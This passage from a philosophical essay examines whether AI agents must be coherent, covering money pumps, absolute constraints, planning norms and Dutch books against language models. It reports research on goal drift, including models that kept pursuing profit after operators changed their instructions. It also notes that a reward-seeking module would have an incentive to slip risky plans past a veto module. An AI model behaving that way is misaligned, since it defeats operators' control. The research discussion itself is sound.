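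This seems right for an agent that starts with fairly ordinary preferences. But if the twitching robot has nothing like a preference, there is nothing for the pressure to change, as Grace accepts. So her argument can explain how a system with weak or conflicting goals might come to pursue them more effectively, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system must have goals.

The strength of the pressure is also unclear. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. It must be able to detect its incoherence, face a realistic chance of losing enough to care, treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its preferences. The courier robot with cyclic preferences could fail the third condition by reasoning that each trade was an improvement,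 so losing 3 credits must have been one too. Grace also points out that humans still violate independence in the Allais paradox, after hundreds of thousands of years in which the pressure could have worked on them.

### The costs of being unexploitable

Bales gives reasons to doubt that the pressure will be strong enough to make AI systems unexploitable, and these reasons are relevant to all three of Grace's routes.

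Making its own preferences coherent can look bad to an agent. Suppose the courier robot, which has cyclic preferences, designs a coherent successor by reversing one of them, so that the successor prefers the lift to the tunnel. The successor will then pay a credit to swap a tunnel slot for a lift slot. The original robot prefers the tunnel, so if it cares which route gets used, whoever uses it, it will see the successor as paying to make things worse. The same problem arises whichever of the three preferences it reverses.

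Developers may also have more useful work to do than removing every incoherence. An exploitable preference does no harm unless something exploits it, and an adversary would usually have to know about the preference and control the goods involved. Someone who wants to take advantage of an AI system could more easily lie to it, threaten it or trade on better information about the stock market. These methods can work even against a perfect maximiser of expected utility, so developers might do more good by improving the system's knowledge of finance. Exact compliance with the axioms may also take too much computation, as Camara's result suggested.

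As for competition, Bales observes that many company boards decide by majority vote. If three directors rank their options the way the courier robot's three criteria ranked its routes, their votes will produce the same cycle. Companies face intense competition and still decide this way, which suggests that the cycles do little harm or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

This is only suggestive, because a board makes relatively few decisions and can notice when it is going in circles, while an AI system might face millions of users who are free to probe it for weaknesses. Bales acknowledges that an adversary with access to an AI system's source code might find some forms of exploitation easier. He also accepts a weaker conclusion, that the need to avoid exploitation will push advanced AI towards approximating a maximiser, especially in situations it is likely to meet and where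 exploitation is a serious risk. That is close to what Grace claims. Researchers have begun to study how strong this effect is in practice by comparing models of different sizes.

### Rewarding more than outcomes

Training pressure depends on what developers reward. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training systems with absolute constraints, which forbid acts such as killing no matter how much good they would do. Almost any act carries some risk of killing someone, so the system needs a way to ignore small risks. It calculates how serious a violation it should expect from each option and rounds the result, so that small enough risks become zero. It compares the value of the outcomes only when options tie after rounding.

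Barrington shows that such an agent doesn't maximise the expected value of outcomes. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling will lead to many other deaths. If it is any other chamber, pulling will only frighten her, and not pulling will have no effect. Suppose a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero. Ronnie should then pull, because he might save many lives. But if he knew the loaded chamber was chamber 1, he shouldn't pull, because he would certainly kill Amber. If he knew it was another chamber, he shouldn't pull either, because he would frighten her without saving anyone.

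This violates the sure-thing principle, a relative of independence. Ronnie seems exploitable, like the agent with the lottery ticket and the die. He won't pull the trigger once he knows which chamber is loaded, so he should be willing to pay a small sum not to find out. Barrington replies that such money pumps show only that the agent brings about a worse outcome than it could have. An agent with absolute constraints doesn't judge its acts by outcomes alone.

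He then argues that training needn't remove the constraints. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward a system that prescribes it when the patient recovers and punish the system heavily when the patient dies. Barrington would punish the system for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers, because the risk was unacceptable. The system would then earn more reward by keeping the constraint than by breaking it for a good outcome. Alternatively, developers could train one module to seek reward and another to veto its riskier plans. The first would learn to place no value on plans that the second would reject.

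So reinforcement learning pushes a system towards maximising reward, but it doesn't necessarily push it towards maximising the value of outcomes. If we count the risk the system took as part of the outcome, we can again describe it as an expected utility maximiser, as we could the twitching robot. The arrangement with two modules also has a weakness, because the first module has an incentive to find plans whose risks the second fails to detect. Barrington admits that a system will look for loopholes in its duties, so developers would have to specify those duties precisely. Even if the training worked well, a developer might relax the constraints after losing customers to rivals with less cautious systems.

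### Coherent agents with small goals

Suppose a money pump shows that the courier robot ought to be coherent. The robot could remain incoherent if its makers have other priorities and nobody exploits it. If it does become coherent, its goals could still be small.

Two coherent couriers can have very different goals. One has a utility of 1 if today's samples reach the laboratory by noon and 0 if they don't. The other gains 1 for every sample that any courier ever delivers, anywhere. The second has reasons to keep itself running, build more couriers and take over other hospitals' deliveries. The first can't affect its utility after noon, though before then it could still do harm, for example by blocking a corridor to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%. Both utility functions satisfy the axioms equally well.

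Bales calls goals like the second courier's "broadly-scoped", meaning that they apply over long periods and large areas and aren't easily satisfied. He says one might argue that an AI with such goals would pursue survival and resources, but the argument would first have to show that AI systems are likely to have such goals. Coherence isn't necessary for far-reaching ambitions either. Bales notes that a democracy's preferences can cycle as one government replaces another, yet democracies have pursued very ambitious goals abroad.

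Coherence also underdetermines beliefs. Bales points out that if we can attribute any probabilities we like to an agent, restricting its utilities won't make the theory informative. We could explain why the courier robot keeps waiting at a broken lift by saying that it wants to deliver the samples and is certain that the lift works. That credence can be coherent even though it conflicts with the sign on the door. However, Bales suggests we might argue that advanced systems will have fairly well-calibrated credences that roughly follow the evidence.

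There is good reason to expect this whatever the system wants. Suppose rival developers build two robots with the same cameras, one that wants to deliver the samples and one that wants to smash them. Both will make worse decisions if they are wrong about whether the lift works. As they gather evidence, their credences about the lift should converge. Evidence can also correct the second robot's desire to take the lift, if the lift turns out to be a poor way of smashing the samples. But no fact about the lift counts against wanting to smash them for its own sake. Training can change that desire, but it will push each robot towards whatever its own developer rewards.

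## A planning agent with intentions that cannot all be carried out

An agent can have sensible goals and still make plans that conflict. Suppose the courier robot needs to drop samples at the north depot and charge its battery at the south charger. It intends to be at the north depot at noon and also intends to be at the south charger at noon, but it believes it can't do both.

Philosophers have proposed norms against combinations like this one. Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, list several, including these, slightly reworded:

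- Intention consistency: don't intend one thing, intend another, and believe that you can't do both.
- Intention-belief consistency: don't intend to do something that you believe you won't do.
- Means-end coherence: don't intend an end, believe that you will achieve it only if you now intend a certain means, and fail to intend that means.

The robot violates intention consistency, and it will come into conflict with the other norms as soon as it moves. It has to turn left to reach the depot and right to reach the charger. If it intends only the left turn, it lacks an intention it needs for reaching the charger. Once it is well on its way north, it will believe it won't be at the charger at noon, although it still intends to be.

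According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), means-end coherence requires an agent to intend a means to its end only if it believes that it has to intend that means, and has to do so now. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth may know that she will cause pain, but she doesn't have to intend the pain, because she can remove the tooth without intending it. A new student who intends to earn a doctorate doesn't have to intend today to submit the final paperwork, if she trusts herself to do it when the time comes.

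### What intentions add to desires

An agent can want to be in two places at noon without being at fault, so if intending to be in both is a fault, intentions must do something that desires don't. On Bratman's account, an intention settles the question of what to do. While the robot merely wants to visit the depot, it can keep weighing the depot against the charger. Once it intends to be at the depot at noon, it treats that choice as settled and works out how to get there.

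*Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff 2013, first published in 1991) draws on Bratman to describe two ways an intention affects an agent's later thinking. The intention gives the agent new problems to solve, such as which route to take, and it rules out options that conflict with it. Real agents can't compare every course of action before choosing, and the world changes while they think. Rao and Georgeff point out that classical decision theory assumes an agent that can make this full comparison.

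An agent has far fewer options to consider when it treats its earlier choices as settled. If the robot has eight one-hour slots and five possible errands for each, there are 390,625 possible schedules. If it fills the slots one at a time and leaves its earlier choices alone, it considers only 40 options. It may miss the best schedule, but it can start work. This only helps if the plans are consistent. If the robot plans to be at both the depot and the charger at noon, it can't rely on being at either when it plans the afternoon.

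### Inconsistent intentions as inconsistent beliefs

If intending to do something involved believing that you will do it, the accuracy argument would apply directly to intentions. Gilbert Harman, Kieran Setiya and others have defended this kind of view, called cognitivism about practical rationality. Brunero sets out the reasoning in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* before rejecting it. On this view, the robot believes that it will be at the depot, that it will be at the charger, and that it can't be at both. These beliefs can't all be true, so the fault lies in the robot's beliefs.

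Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.9 that it will be at the depot at noon and 0.9 that it will be at the charger. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a better Brier score wherever it ends up:

| Where the robot is at noon | Score of 0.9 and 0.9 | Score of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Charger | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1.62 | 0.5 |

Intentions tend to bring about what they are about, and self-fulfilling credences caused trouble for the accuracy argument earlier. They don't here, because credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate than credences of 0.9 and 0.9 however the robot's credences affect where it goes. The inaccuracy of the first pair is always 0.5, and that of the second is never below 0.82.

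The argument depends on how confident an agent must be to intend something. Credences in two incompatible acts are incoherent only if they add up to more than 1. If an agent could intend something with a credence of 0.3 in success, the robot could have both intentions and still have coherent beliefs.

People seem to intend things without believing they will do them. Brunero gives the example of a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no view about whether he will manage it. Bratman's example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but doesn't believe he will, because he knows he tends to go on "autopilot" once he is on his bike.

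Harman replies that such people intend only to try. Brunero answers that this saves the link between intention and belief but makes it useless to the cognitivist. Suppose the man thinks he can lift the log only if he bends his knees, and he doesn't intend to bend them. He is clearly means-end incoherent. But he can *try* to lift the log without bending his knees, so if he intends only to try, he isn't missing any intention he needs. David Velleman says instead that "intend" can mean either planning on an outcome or having it as a goal, and that only planning requires belief. But the man is just as incoherent if lifting the log is only his goal.

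Even when the agent believes it will succeed, cognitivism has trouble explaining means-end coherence. Suppose the robot believes that it will be at the depot, and that it will be there only if it intends to turn left. It should then believe that it intends to turn left. But that belief could be false, and the robot's beliefs would then be coherent even though it lacked the intention. Setiya has tried to solve this problem by arguing that such a false belief about one's own intentions is itself irrational, but Bratman and Brunero think the problem remains.

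Another problem is that lowering both credences to 0.5 makes the robot's beliefs coherent without properly repairing its intentions. If an intention can survive without the belief, as the cyclist's does, the robot still intends to be in both places and its plans still conflict. If it can't, the robot loses both intentions when it needed to drop only one. The sensible repair would be to keep the depot and give up the charger, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. But those credences score 1.62 if the robot ends up at the charger, which is worse than the original pair's score, so they don't dominate the original pair.

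Brunero thinks that a cognitivist with a weaker premise about intention and belief might be able to show that every case of means-end incoherence involves incoherent beliefs. But he denies that this would explain what is wrong with means-end incoherence, because he thinks an explanation should also cover closely related norms on action, and that cognitivism can't do this. He also argues that if we apply all the norms on belief instead of a chosen few, cognitivism makes false predictions about how an agent may escape incoherence. For example, beliefs have to fit the evidence, but the robot could give up its intention about the depot simply because it dislikes the route.

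### Scoring intentions by success

Fullhart and Martinez keep the parallel with belief without treating intentions as beliefs. They call a set of beliefs and intentions coherent if there is a possible world in which the agent has exactly those attitudes, its beliefs are true and it carries out its intentions. The robot's intentions, together with its belief that it can't be in both places, fail this test. Means-end incoherent attitudes also fail it. If the robot never intends to turn left but believes that it must intend to do so to reach the depot, either it won't reach the depot or its belief is false.

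This identifies the conflict but doesn't explain why it is bad. We can try scoring intentions the way the simplest accuracy argument scored beliefs, with the agent gaining R points for each intention it carries out and losing W points for each one it doesn't. If W is greater than R, the robot would score higher with no intention about noon than with two incompatible ones, as was the case with beliefs.

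That condition was plausible for beliefs. The argument has the same structure for intentions, but whether the condition holds depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a nurse is waiting at the depot and another robot has given up its place at the charger, a failed intention could do a lot of harm. If nobody is relying on the robot and it loses nothing by failing, W could be close to zero.

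### Wasted effort

Bratman originally defended the norms by pointing to such bad effects. Agents make plans in order to coordinate what they do over time and with other people, and inconsistent plans serve this purpose poorly. The robot might drive halfway to the depot, turn round for the charger, and reach neither by noon.

Bratman also described a case in which aiming at two incompatible things is a good idea. Someone is playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to guide a missile into a target in each. The games are linked, so hitting one target ends both games, and if he is about to hit both at once they shut down and he hits neither. He knows all this. Suppose he has a 30% chance of hitting a target if he gives it his full attention, and a 25% chance of hitting each if he divides his attention. Because he can't hit both, the two 25% chances add up, and playing both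 games gives him a 50% chance of hitting one.

If the player intends to hit each target, he violates intention consistency and benefits from it. Bratman keeps the norm by denying that the player intends to hit either target and saying that he merely aims at them. This does more than protect the norm by relabeling an exception, because the player's aims work differently from intentions. He wouldn't plan his evening on the assumption that he will hit the left-hand target, and he wouldn't promise anyone the prize for it. The robot's scheduler, in contrast, has scheduled both the depot and the charger for noon and will plan the afternoon around them.

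So the pragmatic defence works best for states that other plans rely on. Mere aims can be inconsistent with one another, though they still seem subject to means-end coherence. A player who aimed at the left-hand target but refused to touch its controls would be making a mistake.

Another weakness of the defence is that it shows only that consistent plans are generally useful. An agent could meet a case in which inconsistent plans would serve it better, perhaps because someone has offered a reward for them, and it is hard to see why the general benefit should matter then. Bratman later appealed to self-governance instead. An agent with conflicting plans has no settled view of what it is doing, so it can't be said to govern itself. This gives people who care about governing their own lives a reason to be consistent, but a robot may not care about that, and its makers may not want it to.

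### Is there a norm at all?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny denies that there is any norm of consistency beyond the reasons for each intention. He doubts that consistency is worth having for its own sake. If the samples are urgent and the battery can wait, the robot has good reason to go to the depot and no good reason to intend to be at the charger at noon. That is enough to explain why the second intention is a mistake, without adding that it conflicts with the first.

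This is less convincing if the reasons are equally strong. Each intention would then be reasonable alone, as credences of 0.61 and 0.4 were in the earlier example, but having both would be unreasonable. Someone who agrees with Kolodny could reply that an intention that won't succeed is pointless, and that at least one of the robot's intentions won't succeed because it can't be in both places. But one of the player's two shots is also certain to miss, and he still has good reason to attempt both because he doesn't know which. So the reply works only if reasons depend on all the facts, including those the agent doesn't know.

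Carlos Núñez raises a different problem, which is that the norms are about belief, and someone can believe something without being certain of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with someone who believes that he can arrive on time only by stealing his neighbour's car. He won't steal it, but he thinks there is a very small chance he could make it by bike. It still seems reasonable for him to intend to arrive on time, which violates means-end coherence.

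Núñez argues that intention-belief consistency fails in the same way. Suppose a patient will die unless the robot brings blood by noon, and the robot has a credence of 0.95 that it will be late. It believes it will be late, but it should still plan its route and drive as fast as it can. Núñez concludes that the norms apply only when the agent plans on the basis of that belief. When the stakes are high, it should plan on the basis of its credences instead. His argument is compatible with the claim that an agent shouldn't intend to do what it is *certain* it won't do.

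The Encyclopedia suggests that in such cases the agent has the goal of arriving on time but doesn't intend it. Núñez would answer that an agent has everything an intention involves if it pursues an end steadily, looks for means to it and rejects whatever conflicts with it. But a basis for relying on the outcome still seems to be missing. The hospital shouldn't cancel its other attempts to find blood just because the robot is on its way.

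But even intentions that people can safely rely on may not all be carried out. Suppose the robot plans twenty deliveries, each with an independent 95% chance of success. The chance that all succeed is only 36%, so the robot should believe that at least one will fail. On Fullhart and Martinez's account, its attitudes are incoherent, because it can't carry out all its intentions if that belief is true. Yet cancelling a delivery would be silly. For an agent with graded beliefs, a strict ban on inconsistency seems too strong.

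### Consistency as a design rule

The first developers of planning agents based on Bratman's ideas didn't need to settle whether the norms were genuine, because they could write them into the software. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined an intention as a kind of persistent goal. The agent keeps the goal until it believes the goal has been achieved or never will be, or until its reason for having the goal lapses. They also required an agent's goals to be compatible with its beliefs, so it can't have a goal it believes is impossible.

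Rao and Georgeff's version is called the belief-desire-intention architecture. It represents each way the world might be as a tree, with branches for the courses of action open to the agent. The agent cuts away the branches it doesn't want to pursue, which leaves its goals. It then keeps only the best of those, which are its intentions. In their example, a politician called Phil can keep his seat in the House of Representatives, run for the Senate or retire. He believes he could retire but doesn't seriously consider it, so that branch is missing from his goals. Rao and Georgeff give the House seat a value of 200, a win in the Senate race 300 and a loss 100, so Phil should run only if his chance of winning is above one half.

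Pruning can remove branches but not add them. The courier robot believes that no course of action would put it at both the depot and the charger at noon, so its trees contain no branch on which it is at both. A robot with this architecture therefore can't intend to be in both places at noon, and so can't violate the norm.

Souza, Moreira and Vieira (2019), in *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic*, put such rules in a form that a program can check. They call an agent program coherent if, among other things:

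- the results of all its adopted plans could be true together;
- it believes that the preconditions of each plan hold;
- each plan serves something it desires;
- it doesn't believe that a plan's result has already come about.

When the agent's beliefs change, it keeps as many of its plans as still fit and drops the others. If it learns that the depot is closed, it drops its planned trip there without anyone having to argue that it should.

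The robot can detect a conflict with these rules and still not know which plan to keep. Joseph, Sierra and Schorlemmer, in *A Coherence-Driven approach to Action Selection*, complain that an agent with the standard architecture often discovers a conflict only after it has chosen a desire to act on, and then aborts the plan and tries another. They propose choosing beliefs, desires and intentions together. Their agent links pairs of these attitudes with weights, positive if the two support each other and negative if they conflict. It then accepts some attitudes and rejects others to respect as much of the total weight as possible.

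Suppose the robot's desire to deliver supports the depot trip with weight 0.8, its desire to recharge supports the charger trip with weight 0.6, and the trips conflict with weight −1. The robot can respect all three links by accepting the delivery and rejecting the charging, or by doing the opposite. Joseph and colleagues note that there are always at least two equally good solutions of this kind, so they add tie-breaking rules. One favours the set with the stronger internal links, here the delivery. Their agent may also give up a belief because it conflicts with a decision. As with Williams's joint score for beliefs and desires, maximising overall coherence can lead an agent to believe what suits its plans.

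### How often to reconsider

An agent that never reconsidered its intentions would drive to the depot even after it had closed, while one that reconsidered constantly would never get there. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this trade-off in a simulated grid where holes appeared and disappeared and an agent scored points by reaching them. They compared "bold" agents, which carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered before every step. According to *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011), bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and cautious agents when it changed fast.

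The reason is that thinking takes time. If a trip takes ten moves and planning takes as long as one move, a bold agent, which plans once, arrives after eleven units of time, and a cautious one, which plans before every move, arrives after twenty. The delay is worthwhile only if the destination has a good chance of ceasing to be worth reaching. A bold agent behaves like a resolute chooser, but it keeps to its plan to save thinking time, so it doesn't need to knowingly choose against its preferences.

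Language-model agents face the same trade-off. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. They ran each version 100 times in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a graph-search puzzle. An intermediate frequency worked best in both. The games paused while the model was generating its output, so delay can't explain why constant planning did worse. Paglieri and colleagues attribute the worse results partly to instability, because an agent backtracks and switches between subgoals when it keeps replacing one imperfect plan with another.

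Other results favour frequent planning. In *PilotRL* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on a set of navigation tasks dropped by 14.96% when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. But the method trained the model to update at every step, which probably put less frequent updates at a disadvantage.

Replanning on a fixed schedule may be the wrong approach. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replanned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. In one setting it replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490, and agents using two other rules replanned more than 100 times without earning more. This fits Bratman's view that an agent should normally leave its intentions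 alone but be ready to reconsider them when something relevant changes.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

Many language-model agents have no separate store of intentions and no rule that keeps their plans consistent. Their goal is a sentence at the start of a long text, and everything they do afterwards adds to that text. Researchers have therefore tested whether these agents keep to the goal, without assuming that they have intentions in Bratman's sense.

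In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and it bought and sold shares each quarter. Emails and news articles then put pressure on it to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but it was never told to change its goal. The drift score compares how the model invests with and without this pressure. If the model puts 80% of its budget into shares that fit its original goal when there is no pressure, and 60% when there is, the score is 0.2.

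They tested four models, with 20 runs in each condition. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated the goal of maximising profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions. Adding an instruction to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other almost eliminated the drift. The high scores are therefore hard to interpret, since a fund manager who hears that the fund's stakeholders care about emissions might be right to reconsider unless told not to.

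In a harder test, the model had instructions to pursue profit first, as a step towards reducing emissions, and to switch to reducing emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters it drifted only slightly, by failing to sell some of its old shares. All the models drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong ones.

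To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, and the models mostly drifted much less. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that models tend to continue their past pattern of behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

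Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With clear instructions, all of them showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its assigned goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. Each condition had only ten runs, and developers have since released much stronger models. A smaller experiment, in which models chose the order of patients in an emergency room, suggested that the effect of a misleading history depends heavily on the setting.

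The word "drift" covers two different failures here. When Arike and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for its goal at the end of the test that combined the pressure with the change of course, it usually gave one that didn't match its instructions. Its actions fitted the goal it stated, so it had apparently changed its goal without becoming incoherent. In Menon and colleagues' version of the switching test, most models that took over from GPT-4o mini correctly identified the new goal and put new money into the right shares, but didn't sell the old ones. This looks like means-end incoherence, because their instructions explicitly required them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

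It might also mean that these models never had the intention. The philosopher Alex Worsnip suggests that attitudes are incoherent only if anyone fully aware of having them would be disposed to give one up. On this view, an agent that sees the conflict clearly and isn't inclined to resolve it doesn't have the attitudes we attributed to it. A model that states the right goal and leaves the old shares alone may then only be reporting its instructions.

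Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the instructions change. After each model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers edited its original instructions to ask for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched. The models that kept pursuing profit didn't do what their operator wanted, but their plans were no less consistent than those of the models that switched. A norm of consistency applies to the plans an agent has at one time, so it doesn't determine whether the agent should keep an old goal or adopt a new one.

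## A language model that chooses by predicting text

A language-model agent's forecasts, plans and choices are all text, and it produces text by estimating how likely each possible next word is. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that such a system can't avoid being incoherent. He thinks more data and computing power won't help, because choosing the most likely thing to say is a different task from choosing the most valuable thing to do.

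A model can use its probabilities to choose words greedily, by always outputting the most likely word, or by sampling, which outputs each word about as often as its probability indicates. Chatbots typically do something close to sampling. Goldstein's argument covers both methods, but it is easier to follow with greedy selection.

### The two assumptions

Goldstein first assumes that an ideally rational model's answer probabilities respect the meaning of sentences, a property he calls semantic coherence. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 when someone asks whether the lift is working, it must also give "no" a probability of 0.6 when someone asks whether the lift is not working (ignoring evasive answers). All its answers must come from a single set of probabilities for the propositions involved.

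Real models don't always meet this condition. In the reversal curse, for example, a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can't answer "Who was the first woman in space?" A bookmaker can easily exploit such failures. Suppose a model prices a ticket at 60 cents if it pays $1 when "the lift is working", but at 50 cents if it pays $1 when "the lift is not out of order". The bookmaker can sell the model the first ticket and buy the second, for a certain profit of 10 cents. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise equivalent sentences and so was open to Dutch books. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a Dutch book to test whether a model's probabilities belong to events or only to descriptions of them. Goldstein wants to show that even a model without these failures would be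 exploitable.

Goldstein's second assumption is that the model spreads its probability over several answers. A model trained to predict text does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If 40% of writers would continue a sentence one way and 60% another, the model should give those continuations probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Goldstein adds that training usually includes a penalty that discourages extreme predictions.

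The two assumptions already cause trouble with yes-or-no questions. Let A be the proposition that the lift is on the ground floor and B the proposition that it is on the third floor, so A and B can't both be true. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A and 0.4 for B. Semantic coherence then requires it to give "yes" a probability of 0.8 for "A or B". With greedy selection, the model therefore denies both A and B but affirms that one of them is true. Some philosophers wouldn't object, because they think it is reasonable to assert your best guess about each question. Goldstein leaves that dispute open and moves on to bets and choices, where inconsistency is harder to excuse.

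### Three hypotheses about a probability

Suppose someone asks the model how likely A is, as a percentage. The possible answers are now themselves probabilities, and the model can be unsure which to give. In Goldstein's example it divides its weight among three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
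| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis obeys the probability axioms. The three hypotheses give different answers about A, so the most likely answer is the first hypothesis's, 30%. The most likely answer about B is 40% for the same reason. But the second and third hypotheses both give "30%" for "A or B", so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and is more likely than the first hypothesis's "70%". The greedy model therefore says that A is 30% likely, B is 40% likely, and "A or B" is only 30% likely.

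Goldstein turns these answers into a Dutch book by describing a casino in the prompt and asking for the price at which the model would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100 if a proposition is true. The model will buy a bet on A for $30, buy a bet on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If A or B is true, it wins $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another, and if neither is true, no more money changes hands, so it loses $40 in every case.

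A person with the same uncertainty would avoid this by averaging. Her credence in A would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%. Her credence in B would be 25%, and her credence in "A or B" would be their sum, 46%. This always works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whereas the most likely values need not add up in this way. So the model has the information it needs for coherent answers, and the error comes from picking the most likely answer to each question separately.

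Goldstein acknowledges in a footnote that this kind of incoherence arises only if the leading hypothesis has a weight below 0.5 and the others agree with one another about some questions but not others. If the first hypothesis had a weight of 0.6, the greedy model would follow it on every question and answer 30%, 40% and 70%. A greedy model can therefore be coherent without being certain of anything.

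### Cycles by majority vote

The argument about choices has the same structure. Suppose the model has to choose between two of the actions A, B and C at a time, and that its answers reflect these weights on possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The rankings that put A above B have a total weight of 0.6, so the greedy model picks A over B. It also picks B over C and C over A, each by 0.6 to 0.4. (Goldstein's text gives the weights for A and B as 0.8 and 0.2 at one point, but his table implies 0.6 and 0.4.) If the model starts with C and a dealer charges a little for each swap, it will pay to trade C for B, B for A, and A for C, ending up with the option it started with and less money.

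We can think of the weights as five voters, two with the first ranking and one with each of the others. Each voter is consistent, but on every pair three voters outvote the other two, and the results form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in the eighteenth century. The robot with three criteria for choosing a route had cyclic preferences for the same reason.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) apply Condorcet's idea to real models. They had seven open-weight models make repeated comparisons between jokes, cities, isotopes and possible victims of a runaway car. They tried to predict each model's choices from a mixture of several consistent rankings, with some random answers added. The mixture was often better than a single ranking at predicting choices that hadn't been used for fitting.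 This resembles Goldstein's mechanism, although Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings. For one model, Gemma 4 31B, a single ranking was enough in three of the four tasks.

A model can spread its probability over every possible ranking and still have no cycle, so Goldstein's claim that a cycle is guaranteed once the probability is spread over enough rankings is too strong. Suppose the model gives 0.25 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.15 to each of the other five. It then picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each by 0.55 to 0.45, which is not a cycle. Whether a cycle occurs depends on how the rankings disagree as well as how many there are. A model that compares thousands of things probably has a cycle somewhere, but cycles could still be rare. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) computed transitivity from the probabilities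 of the answers and reports scores between 0.957 and 1, where 1 means no cycles.

Goldstein also says that sampling makes the problem worse. He is right that it makes a model easier to exploit. A dealer can repeat an offer until the model accepts it, so a model whose choice between just two options varies could keep paying to swap them back and forth. But in his example, sampling makes cycles less common. If the model samples an answer to each of the three questions, the answers form a cycle in one direction or the other 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% of the time, while greedy selection produces a cycle every time.

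### The agent of the conversation

In all these examples, the model answers each question in a fresh session. But within one conversation, its earlier answers are part of the text it has to continue. If it has already answered that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, a good enough predictor will answer that "A or B" is 70% likely. Goldstein accepts that a model could in principle be coherent within a conversation.

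There is some evidence that this happens. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's return falling within a certain range the next day. The answers were incoherent when they asked each question in a separate session, but the incoherence almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events in one query.

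Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be coherent across all conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one conversation. This fits an existing view that chatbots role-play different characters in response to different prompts.

In his examples, the character depends on which question comes first. Suppose the model treats each of its answers as ruling out every hypothesis that disagrees with it. If the first question is about A, it answers 30%, which leaves only the first hypothesis, so it must then give "A or B" a probability of 70%. If the first question is about "A or B", it answers 30%, which rules out the first hypothesis, so it can then give A a probability of at most 20%. Order matters for choices too. If the model first chooses between A and B, it picks A and ends up ranking A first. If it first chooses between A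 and C, it picks C and ends up ranking A last.

A bookmaker could still profit by opening a new conversation for each bet, but it isn't obvious that this would show any irrationality. Suppose two technicians disagree about the lift, and a bookmaker buys a ticket from one for 40 cents and sells it to the other for 60. The bookmaker is certain to make 20 cents, though neither technician is incoherent. If each conversation with the model has its own agent, those agents too can disagree without any of them being incoherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) similarly recommends testing a model's coherence within a fixed role, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should cohere.

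The losses matter more if the sessions share a budget. A hospital that runs a hundred copies of a purchasing assistant on one account can lose money because the copies disagree, whether or not we call them one agent. The simplest remedy would be to give the copies a shared record of earlier decisions.

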